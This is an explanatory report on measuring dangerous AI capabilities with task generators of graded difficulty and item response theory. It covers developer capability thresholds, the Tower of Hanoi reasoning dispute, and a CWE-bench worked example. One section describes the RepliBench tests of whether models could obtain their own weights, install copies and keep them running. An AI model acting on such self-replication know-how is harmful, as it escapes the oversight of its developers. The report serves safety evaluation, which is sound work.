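# Using tests of graded difficulty to locate dangerous capability thresholds in AI models

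## What is a difficulty dial, and what threshold is it meant to find?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Since 2023, several of these companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous abilities and promise extra safeguards once a model has one of them. The safeguards are tighter security around the model, limits on its use, and sometimes a delay in development. An ability that triggers these safeguards is called a capability threshold.

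It is hard to know when a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. One proposed method is to give the model tasks whose difficulty testers can raise step by step, and see where it starts to fail. A test at a single level of difficulty shows only how often the model passes at that level, while a graded test could also show how far the model is below the threshold and how quickly new models are closing that gap.

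### Thresholds written in words

The examples here come from three developers' frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a replacement, but the 2025 version still appears to apply.

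OpenAI has two capability thresholds for cyberattack, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI deploys a model at High only after sufficiently reducing the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model Astra had become the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It describes a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them against "many well-protected systems" without a human directing it at every stage.

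Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met under either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, defined as observing or expecting "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, with automated research a plausible and substantial cause. Anthropic compares this rate both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity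 would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

A model reaches Google's threshold for harmful manipulation when, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specified high-stakes situations, so that one could reasonably expect additional harm "at severe scale". Google labels this level exploratory and calls the research behind it nascent. OpenAI and Anthropic have no equivalent threshold. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework, and Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include manipulation or cyberattack.

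None of these thresholds is a test score. A reader who knew a model's result on every published benchmark would still have to argue about whether "many well-protected systems" or "substantially change beliefs" applied to it. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its 2023 policy relied on evaluations chosen in advance and a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, reasoning that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or prove too cautious, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to fix a precise buffer. Google likewise concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

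Some thresholds cannot be fully assessed by testing a single model. A doubled rate of progress, for example, describes a company or an industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic relied on its expectations of future models when it determined in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold.

Scores have a clearer use one step earlier, in Google's alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These thresholds may draw on evaluation results as well as expert judgement. Google looks more closely at a model that reaches one, and may move the alert threshold if it finds the model is still far from the critical level. A graded test fits most naturally here, as a warning that a model may soon meet the written definition of the critical level, with people still deciding whether it does.

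### Turning the dial

A task family is a set of tasks of one kind that differ in content or difficulty. A task generator is a program that produces new tasks of one family on demand, and a difficulty dial is a setting of that program meant to make its tasks harder or easier. For example, multiplication problems are a task family, a program that produces new ones is a task generator, and the number of digits is its difficulty dial.

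Testers run a model on many tasks at each setting and plot its chance of success against difficulty. The result is a success curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model succeeds on 95% of tasks at setting 1, 80% at setting 2, 50% at setting 3, 20% at setting 4 and 5% at setting 5. The curve passes through 50% at setting 3, so on the usual convention setting 3 is where the model's ability lies. (The Rasch model, the simplest statistical treatment of such data, assumes a curve of much this shape.)

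The crossing depends on the success rate the tester requires. The same model on the same tasks crosses at setting 2 if the tester requires 80% success, and at setting 4 if 20% is enough. The data give no reason to prefer either rate, so the tester has to choose based on the risk. A company that wanted to replace its research staff would need a model that works reliably. An attacker who can easily try again needs much less reliability. If ten attempts were independent, a 20% chance of success on each would give about an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A model's attempts at the same task are seldom fully independent, since it tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure would usually be lower. Even so, a report that gives only the 50% crossing can make a model look further from danger than it is.

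Developers often publish only an average score, not a curve showing how success changes with difficulty. In capture-the-flag exercises, contestants solve security puzzles to recover a hidden piece of text. OpenAI said that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). These two averages don't show whether the newer model had begun to solve the hardest puzzles or had only stopped failing the moderate ones, which is the difference that matters for a threshold about well-protected systems.

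The invented model averages 50% over its five settings. An average depends on the mix of tasks, so removing settings 4 and 5 would raise it to 75% with no change in the model. An average also hides the shape of the curve. Another model might succeed on 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40% of tasks at the five settings. It would have the same average and the same 50% crossing, but it would solve 40% of the hardest tasks, compared with 5% for the original model, and would never reach 80%, even on the easiest.

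A curve can be informative only where the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If the model passes every task at every setting, the crossing lies above setting 5, but the data cannot show how far above. The test has hit its ceiling, and two models of very different ability would both score 100%. If the model fails everything, the crossing lies below setting 1. Total success is worse for a safety team because it leaves the team unable to rule anything out, whereas total failure in a sound test is evidence that the model falls short of whatever the harder settings represent. But total failure can also come from a fault in the test, such as a broken tool, so testers have to check that the model had a fair chance.

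The number of tasks also limits precision. If a model passes 10 of 20 tasks at setting 3, its 50% success rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 28 to 72%. The invented curve falls by 30 points per setting near its middle, so the setting 3 result alone could place the 50% crossing up to about 0.7 of a setting to either side. Fitting one curve to all five settings narrows that range.

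A true task generator helps with several of these problems. It can supply more tasks at any difficulty setting, the model cannot have memorised them because they are new, and testers can raise the difficulty if a model reaches the test's ceiling. Most published tests of dangerous capabilities instead use fixed task sets. Experts write the tasks or take them from competitions, and researchers order them by difficulty afterwards, for instance by how long people needed. These sets often have few hard tasks, and adding more means paying experts to write them. Answers can also leak into the training data of later models. One advantage of a fixed set is that its order is based on how people or models actually performed, whereas a dial setting gives only the difficulty the designer intended until someone checks it against results.

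### What else moves the curve

Researchers can give a setting meaning by having people do the same tasks and measuring their performance, usually as the time they take. This measurement is the human baseline. It lets researchers replace "the model succeeds half the time at setting 3", which means little to an outsider, with "the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a practised professional four hours", which a manager or regulator can picture. The time horizon, a measure of ability in units of human working time, is based on this idea. A baseline is hard to interpret without a description of its participants, because a newcomer to a field may need days for what a specialist does in an afternoon.

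The model's working conditions matter as much. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. In the arithmetic example, a student with pencil and paper makes more mistakes as the numbers get longer, but the same student with a calculator gets nearly everything right at any setting. Google says it tries to use suitable scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps) and computing power, so that it tests the systems others will probably build with the model. It says it does this because outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing the risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and for manipulation.

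Google considers AI research an exception. It does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may also use evidence of how much its models have sped up its own work.

Elicitation includes setting a token budget, the limit on how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may process on one task. Hard tasks tend to need more steps, so a tight budget lowers scores most at the hard end of the curve. If the invented model's failures at settings 4 and 5 came mostly from runs that hit the limit, then its scores of 20% and 5% reflect the budget as much as the model, and a tester who allowed more tokens would find the crossing at a harder setting. In the statement that Axios reported, OpenAI linked its models' recent gains in cybersecurity particularly to their ability to work for longer on their own. A crossing therefore depends on a model's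 tools and budget as well as the model, and a comparison between two models is fair only if testers have tried equally hard with both.

### From a crossing to a claim about risk

Even if the testers have done all this well and the 50% crossing is at setting 3, a claim about danger still requires three inferences: from dial setting to difficulty, from test tasks to real tasks, and from real tasks to harm.

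A higher dial setting does not necessarily make a task harder. If the dial sets the number of digits in a multiplication problem, 1,000 × 1,000 ranks above 87 × 96, though most people would find it easier. Making a task longer may tire a person without making it harder for a model. The steps may also be uneven, so that moving from setting 2 to setting 3 takes a small improvement and moving from 3 to 4 takes an enormous one. In that case, a team whose models have climbed one setting a year to reach setting 3 cannot conclude that they will reach setting 5 in two more years.

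Even a perfect dial controls difficulty only for test tasks. A capture-the-flag puzzle has a solution, and the contestant knows it. Someone attacking a well-protected real system has no assurance that there is a way in, and staff may be watching for intruders. The validity gap is the difference between what a test score suggests and what the model does on real tasks. A model may do worse outside the test because real work is messier, or better because real users can help it when it gets stuck and can spend more on it than the testers did.

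Harm also depends on other factors, many of them outside the model. For its misuse thresholds, Google counts only the harm added to what would happen without generative AI, so a claim about harm needs an estimate of what attackers could already do. Google recommends only moderately strict security for models at its cyber threshold, partly because automated defence and social adaptation could reduce the effect of a stolen model. OpenAI takes its own safeguards into account when it estimates the likelihood of severe harm. A model may therefore be an acceptable risk in a small trial with vetted users but not as a free download, even though its success curve would be the same in both cases.

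## Do task generators really control difficulty?

Every task generator relies on its designer's guess about what makes the tasks hard. The designer picks something countable, such as the length of a plan or the number of pieces in a puzzle, and the difficulty setting increases it. Researchers have checked several of these guesses against the results of real models, and higher settings usually lead to more failures. It is much less certain that each step up adds the same amount of difficulty, or that a model fails because it lacks the ability the test is supposed to measure.

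### Settings and levels

*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) describes generators for 28 families of symbolic problems, including logical proofs, planning and systems of equations. Each generator has a single difficulty setting, a decimal number that controls the size of the problem, such as the depth of a proof, the number of variables or the length of a plan. A proof can't have 3.4 steps, so the generator randomly rounds such quantities up or down. In the usual form of this technique, 3.4 becomes 3 in 60% of tasks and 4 in 40%, so the average task size rises smoothly with the setting. Separate programs, such as theorem provers, check the answers.

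Lacombe and colleagues tested the difficulty dial on OpenAI's GPT-5 family at two settings, 0 and 5, with 200 problems per task at each. They report that the dial works as intended "for most tasks", which implies that it doesn't for some. The dial is continuous, but results at two settings can't show whether moving from 0 to 1 lowers a model's success rate as much as moving from 4 to 5. That matters little for producing training data, the generators' main purpose, but it matters a good deal for measuring how far a model is from a threshold.

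Berseth (2026) tests this more fully in *Agentick*, which has 37 task generators for small grid worlds where an agent finds its way through mazes, matches keys to doors or herds sheep into a pen. Each generator has four levels, and a higher level increases several things at once, such as grid size, the number of objects and episode length. Berseth calls the levels design choices, and checks whether higher levels are harder by having four agents attempt 25 layouts of every task at every level. Two of the agents are the language models GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The third is the same Qwen model after training on 250,000 example moves. The fourth, PPO, learned from scratch by trial and error. Their success rates, in percent, were as follows.

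| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert | Relative fall, easy to expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4 | 33.2 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 61.8% |
| PPO | 60.6 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.5 | 25.9 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on examples | 64.7 | 46.7 | 36.9 | 30.3 | 53.1% |

Every agent scores lower at each harder level, so on average the levels are in the right order. The drops are far from equal, though. GPT-5 mini loses 16 points between easy and medium and only 3 between hard and expert. The untrained Qwen model loses 1.2 points between hard and expert, which could be chance with 925 episodes per level.

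Which agent is better also depends on the difficulty level. PPO beats GPT-5 mini on easy tasks but loses to it at every other level. Berseth trained a separate PPO policy for each task at each level, so PPO's curve reflects how hard each level is to learn rather than how well a single trained agent handles increasing difficulty.

Training on examples tripled the Qwen model's success at expert level. A developer that trains a model on a generator's output can move the crossing on that generator without improving the model as much elsewhere, even when every test task is new.

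The averages hide large differences between tasks. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 all succeeded in at least 96% of episodes on one task, which involves discovering how to combine tools. All three scored zero on five others, including a graph-colouring puzzle. The same word, "hard", covers tasks these models have nearly mastered and tasks they can't do at all. (They are cheap models, and Berseth didn't test the flagship versions.)

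A task generator's difficulty setting can have an exact mathematical meaning without measuring how hard the task is for a model. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a model must find the right true-or-false values for *k* hidden variables by trial. A random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the chance is 1 in 32 when *k* = 5 and 1 in 1,024 when *k* = 10. These odds measure difficulty for random guessing. In another of the paper's tasks, a search through a branching tree with 36 queries, GPT-5 collected 58% of the maximum reward, the much smaller Qwen3-4B collected 75%, and a simple search rule of a few lines collected 94%.

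### When a language model writes the tasks

Practical computer tasks have no obvious numerical setting that makes them harder, so *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write them. A program picks a category such as log analysis, a complexity level between a single command and a multi-step sequence, and a scenario such as an engineer looking for a fault. The model then writes the task, the computer environment and the automatic tests for success. The program sets the difficulty by describing the complexity level in the model's prompt.

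In the last step, OpenAI's model o3 attempts each task 16 times, and the program keeps only tasks that o3 solves at least once. This removes about half of the candidates and leaves 3,255.

The filter is useful because many of the tasks it rejects are probably impossible or badly described, but it doesn't distinguish broken tasks from very hard ones. If o3's attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the task survives with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. That is 97% for a task o3 solves one time in five, 56% for one it solves one time in twenty, and 15% for one it solves one time in a hundred. Tasks that o3 can never solve are all removed, so the ability of the filtering model limits how hard the remaining tasks can be.

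Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this "capability ceiling". It mattered little for their purpose, which was to train small models. It is a serious fault in a threshold test, because the model of most interest is usually stronger than any model available to filter the tasks. The tasks that passed the filter also tend to be easy, and o3 solved roughly half of them on all 16 attempts. Filtering again with a newer model would raise the ceiling, but it would also change the mix of tasks, so old and new scores would no longer be comparable.

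Generators that check answers with a solver have a milder version of this problem, because a theorem prover doesn't share a language model's weaknesses. Reasoning Core gives its solvers more time at higher difficulty settings but stops those that stall, so it could still lose some of the hardest tasks.

A model's score on the generated tasks is also weak evidence of how well it will do on tasks that people write. The best model Gandhi and colleagues trained solved 59.0% of a held-out set of generated tasks but only 6.7% of TerminalBench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks curated by people.

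### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi

A public argument about what a dial measures began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave these models four puzzles, each with a size *N* as its difficulty dial:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *N* disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
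- In Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue checkers swap sides.
- In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges *N* blocks into a given set of stacks.

The models had to write out every move, and a program checked them. As *N* rose, accuracy declined and then dropped to almost nothing at around 8 disks in Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models began to show less of their working, although they had plenty of token budget left. Giving them the solution method made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues called the drop a "complete accuracy collapse" and concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

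*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) shows that the same *N* can require very different numbers of moves in the four puzzles. Tower of Hanoi needs 2ᴺ − 1 moves and Checker Jumping needs (*N* + 1)² − 1, while the number in Blocks World grows only in proportion to *N*. Raising *N* from 5 to 10 increases the moves from 31 to 1,023 in Tower of Hanoi and from 35 to 120 in Checker Jumping, and roughly doubles them in Blocks World. The number of moves is no better for comparing difficulty across puzzles, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues accept this, and use *N* mainly to follow a model within one puzzle.

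Lawsen (2025) replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that the reply started as a joke, but they consider some of its criticisms legitimate. The most damaging criticism is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Apple's researchers had increased the number of pairs beyond the point where the puzzle could be solved, and had scored the models as failing.

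Lawsen also objected that long solutions don't fit in the space allowed. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). This undermines the results for 13 or more disks, but it can't explain a collapse at 8, where the answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. For that, Lawsen suggested that models stop long answers before they reach the limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy, though in few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning.

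In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept the main finding, supported by evidence that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could run out of output space.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed most of the pressure on output space, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. In River Crossing, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with 4 or 5 pairs and a three-person boat. The puzzle was hard when there were few valid routes, which depends on the boat as well as the number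 of pairs, so the number of pairs, which Apple had used to set difficulty, was the wrong quantity to vary.

The Tower of Hanoi collapse is real, but it may come from small errors adding up over more moves rather than from a failure of reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, regardless of the number of disks and independently of its other moves. It would solve the puzzle with 5 disks 97% of the time (0.999³¹), 8 disks 77%, 10 disks 36% and 12 disks 2%. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate.

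Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, worked out a more careful version of this idea. They found that independent errors fit the data poorly, and proposed that small errors build up over the length of a task until they pass a limit and produce a wrong answer. In their formula, success depends on the length of the task *c*, a noise rate *r*, and a number *q* that reflects how many wrong answers compete with the right one. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

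success = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r c*²)).

Success stays close to 100% for short tasks, then falls as tasks get longer. Since *r* and *c*² appear only as a product, a model needs a quarter of the noise to handle a task twice as long at the same success rate. In Tower of Hanoi, if *c* is the number of moves, a task twice as long has about one more disk. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks and three models with 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one.

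A fixed error rate per move has been proposed as an alternative to a collapse of reasoning, and it seems the better explanation for failures on long repetitive tasks. It fits less easily with one of Apple's observations. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12, a difference that a fixed error rate would not produce.

Malek and colleagues distinguish difficult tasks from tedious ones. Their generators make a model count more words in longer passages, for example, or follow longer chains of arithmetic. People would find the larger versions boring but no harder to understand, yet the models fail them. Making a task easier doesn't guarantee more success either. When the researchers changed a few words in 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious, models that did well on the originals often failed the trivial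 versions, frequently by repeating reasoning from the famous puzzle.

Accuracy still collapses in later models, but at a different level of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (both since replaced by newer models), on nine puzzles with adjustable difficulty. They found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They define the collapse point as the steepest part of the success curve, and treat an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching rather than real reasoning. That inference is weak, because their own approximation for Tower of Hanoi, in which success is per-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps, gives an abrupt fall even for a model that reasons equally well at every step.

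The difficulty at which a model starts to fail also depends heavily on the system around it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built on language models that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Even a minor setting can matter. When Shojaee and colleagues turned off the randomness in how DeepSeek-R1 picks its words, it collapsed at 4 blocks in Blocks World, compared with 30 when the randomness was on. A safety team that saw a model fail at 8 disks would learn something about its reliability in long written answers, but very little about its ability to plan.

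### Graded tests of dangerous abilities

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, which measures whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. It covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies, and keeping them running. The areas contain 86 tasks in 20 families, and families have harder and easier variants.

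The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, but on only 9 when tested on the hardest variants. The harder variants therefore separate what a model can sometimes do from what it can't yet do. The success standard is lenient, though, because a model could meet it with about a 7% chance of success on each attempt, if attempts were independent. Models did well on some technical components but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The Institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but were improving rapidly.

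According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to self-replicate in real conditions. The overall success rate doesn't show how much of the rise came from the hardest variants of the tests.

*SOCK* (2025) grades five self-replication tasks by levels that rise in both difficulty and risk. Difficulty and risk need not rise together for every model, since a model might fail a fairly harmless task and pass a more dangerous one. A reader who saw only the highest level a model had reached could miss its failure on the less dangerous task.

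*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) introduces Random-Crypto, which generates capture-the-flag security puzzles from 50 types of cryptographic scheme. Each type belongs to one of three difficulty levels, and the generator varies details such as keys and hidden text. This can produce an almost endless supply of puzzles, but changing the details doesn't make them harder. To raise the difficulty, a tester has to switch to another type of puzzle, which may require different knowledge. The researchers generated 5,000 puzzles for training but used only 50 for testing, which they had checked by hand.

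*CREBench* (2026) comes closer to controlling difficulty directly. Its challenges, built from 48 cryptographic algorithms, ask a model to work out what a compiled program does. They differ in how the program handles its keys, which adds variety, and in how complex the compiled program is, which sets the difficulty. The same algorithm can therefore appear in easier and harder forms, but the steps between them come from software settings and may not be equal for a model.

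None of these generators combines a continuous difficulty setting with a link to an official capability threshold. Reasoning Core has such settings, but it covers logic, planning and similar formal problems, and Lacombe and colleagues connect none of the settings to a developer's safety framework. *RepliBench* tests a dangerous ability, but with a fixed set of tasks. Anyone linking such a setting to a threshold would first have to show that it matches difficulty for models, usually by estimating difficulty from the models' passes and failures.

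## How does item response theory put models and tasks on one scale?

Item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from test results rather than a designer's guess. Psychologists developed it for exams, so that examiners could compare students who sat different papers. Task difficulty and model ability have to be estimated together, because a task is hard if good models fail it and a model is good if it passes hard tasks. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole table of passes and failures.

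### The formulas

In the Rasch model, the simplest version, success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of passing a task of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. A task's difficulty is therefore the ability a model needs to pass it half the time, and a model's ability is the difficulty at which its chance of passing is 50%.

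The unit of this scale is the logit. One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every task by about 2.7. The gain in percentage points varies by task, so the same step might raise a model's chance of success from 50 to 73% on one task and from 12 to 27% on a harder one. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. Researchers therefore choose a zero by convention, often the average ability.

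The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each task its own discrimination:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

For the same model with ability 1, the chances become:

| Discrimination | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
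| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 27% |
| 1 (Rasch) | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 2% |

Under the Rasch model, if all models attempt the same tasks, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many it passes. When tasks can also differ in discrimination, the estimate depends on which tasks the model passes as well, so two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates, as *Position* (2025) notes.

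The order of difficulty can also depend on the model. Suppose two tasks both have difficulty 1, but the first has discrimination 0.5 and the second has discrimination 2. A model with ability 0 passes the first task 38% of the time and the second 12%. A model with ability 2 passes the first 62% of the time and the second 88%. The second task is therefore harder for the weaker model and easier for the stronger one, which complicates building a test whose levels get harder in the same order for every model.

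*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) compared the two formulas on 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. The two-parameter formula fitted the results better, but the ability estimates from the two formulas had a correlation of 0.995. The choice of formula therefore hardly affects how agents rank, though it could considerably affect predictions of success on tasks far above an agent's ability, where the table's figures range from 2 to 27%.

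### A worked case: CWE-bench

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make software safe. Each of the 250 tasks is a real open-source project in which the researchers planted security flaws. The agent gets the code and a description of the likely threats, but no hint about what the flaws are or where to look. It passes if its repair prevents exploitation of the planted weakness and the software still works. Eleven agents attempted each task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, at 67%.

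The researchers fitted a Rasch model and sorted the agents into three tiers. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra are in the top tier, two agents are in the middle tier, and five are in the lower tier. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top tier, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lower tier.

Rearranging the formula shows that ability minus difficulty equals the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The top tier is then 1.21 logits above the median task, the middle tier 0.45 above it and the lower tier 0.32 below it. The tiers are almost evenly spaced, with gaps of 0.76 and 0.77 logits, so each has about twice the odds of success of the one below.

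These distances also give predictions for other tasks. On a task two logits harder than the median, the three tiers would succeed about 31, 17 and 9% of the time. The top tier's lead over the lower tier shrinks from 35 percentage points to 22, although the ability gap between them is the same.

Sixty-six of the 250 tasks have an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent should solve each of them less than half the time. When the researchers refitted the item response model 300 times, the 95% interval for this count was 48 to 78 tasks. Roughly a fifth to a third of the tasks are therefore still hard for the best agent, and the test has not reached its ceiling.

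It is much less clear how far the hardest tasks lie above the agents' ability. All 44 attempts failed on each of 20 tasks, but a task just out of reach and one far out of reach could both produce that result. The researchers know that these tasks are possible, because each comes with a reference repair that passes the checks. Gandhi and colleagues could not be sure of this for the tasks that o3 never solved, and discarded them.

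"Ability" here also reflects more than skill, because the researchers counted an attempt as a failure if a provider's safety filter declined the request. An agent with a strict filter would get an ability estimate below its actual skill, which is a serious distortion in a test meant to find out what a model could do if misused.

### Choosing the most informative tasks

Testers learn little from tasks that an AI model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. In the Rasch model, the information from one attempt is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. For an AI model with ability 1, a task of difficulty 3 gives 0.10 and a task of difficulty 6 gives less than 0.01.

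The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five tasks at exactly the model's level give a standard error of 0.4 logits. If the tasks are two logits above the model's level, the same precision requires about 60 tasks.

Adaptive testing uses item response theory to shorten tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts by assuming the model has average ability and gives it a task of about that difficulty. After each answer, the system updates its ability estimate and picks the next task at random from the five most informative ones left. It gives at least 30 tasks and stops when the standard error is small enough or the model has done 500. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 5,600 questions, 41 questions were enough to come within 0.157 of the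 full-test ability estimate on average, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3.

The method also seems to work for agents, whose attempts cost far more than answers to multiple-choice questions. Bulut used the SWE-bench Verified results to simulate an adaptive test for each run, and ability estimates from 25 tasks correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500.

Adaptive testing needs a bank of tasks of known difficulty. Li and colleagues could draw on results from more than 3,000 models on a public leaderboard. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cautions that such a bank may not exist for new tests or for safety-critical tasks, and few developers would publish thousands of results on tasks such as self-replication.

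Calibration can also leave out the hardest tasks. Before estimating difficulties, Li and colleagues removed questions on which the models' results barely varied, including any that no model had answered correctly. That makes sense for ranking existing models, since such questions can't separate them, but it discards the tasks that a threshold test most needs, as Gandhi and colleagues' filter does. Li and colleagues also found that their difficulty estimates carried over reasonably well to newer models and to model families left out of the calibration, so a question bank can stay useful when new models appear.

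### Predicting difficulty before any attempt

If researchers could predict difficulty from the task itself, they could place a new task on the scale without waiting for a model to solve it. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas such as coding, mathematics, web browsing and cybersecurity. They fitted a Rasch model to the results of 497 agents, then tried to predict the fitted difficulties from information available in advance, such as the length and structure of the task description. The most useful single predictor was how uncertain one language model was about each next word of another model's written reasoning about the task.

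They scored the predictions by rank correlation within each benchmark, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. Predictions using all the clues scored 0.399 when the predictor had seen other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on benchmarks it had never seen. Predictions using only the length of the description scored about 0.1 in both cases. A correlation of 0.4 could help a designer choose which of many candidate tasks to try first, but it is far too weak to fix a single task's place on the scale. For a new kind of danger, the 0.225 for unfamiliar benchmarks is the more relevant figure.

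Krsteski and Meyer also show how such predictions can look better than they are. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. Predictions using the fitted difficulties reach 0.937 on this measure, but predictions that give every task the same difficulty still reach 0.715, because knowing which agents are strong also improves the result.

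People's judgements of difficulty are not a safe substitute for estimates based on models' answers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, used the answers of 22 language models to estimate the difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. Models may find different questions hard than people do, or the writers may have misjudged what people find hard.

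### Linking benchmarks into one index

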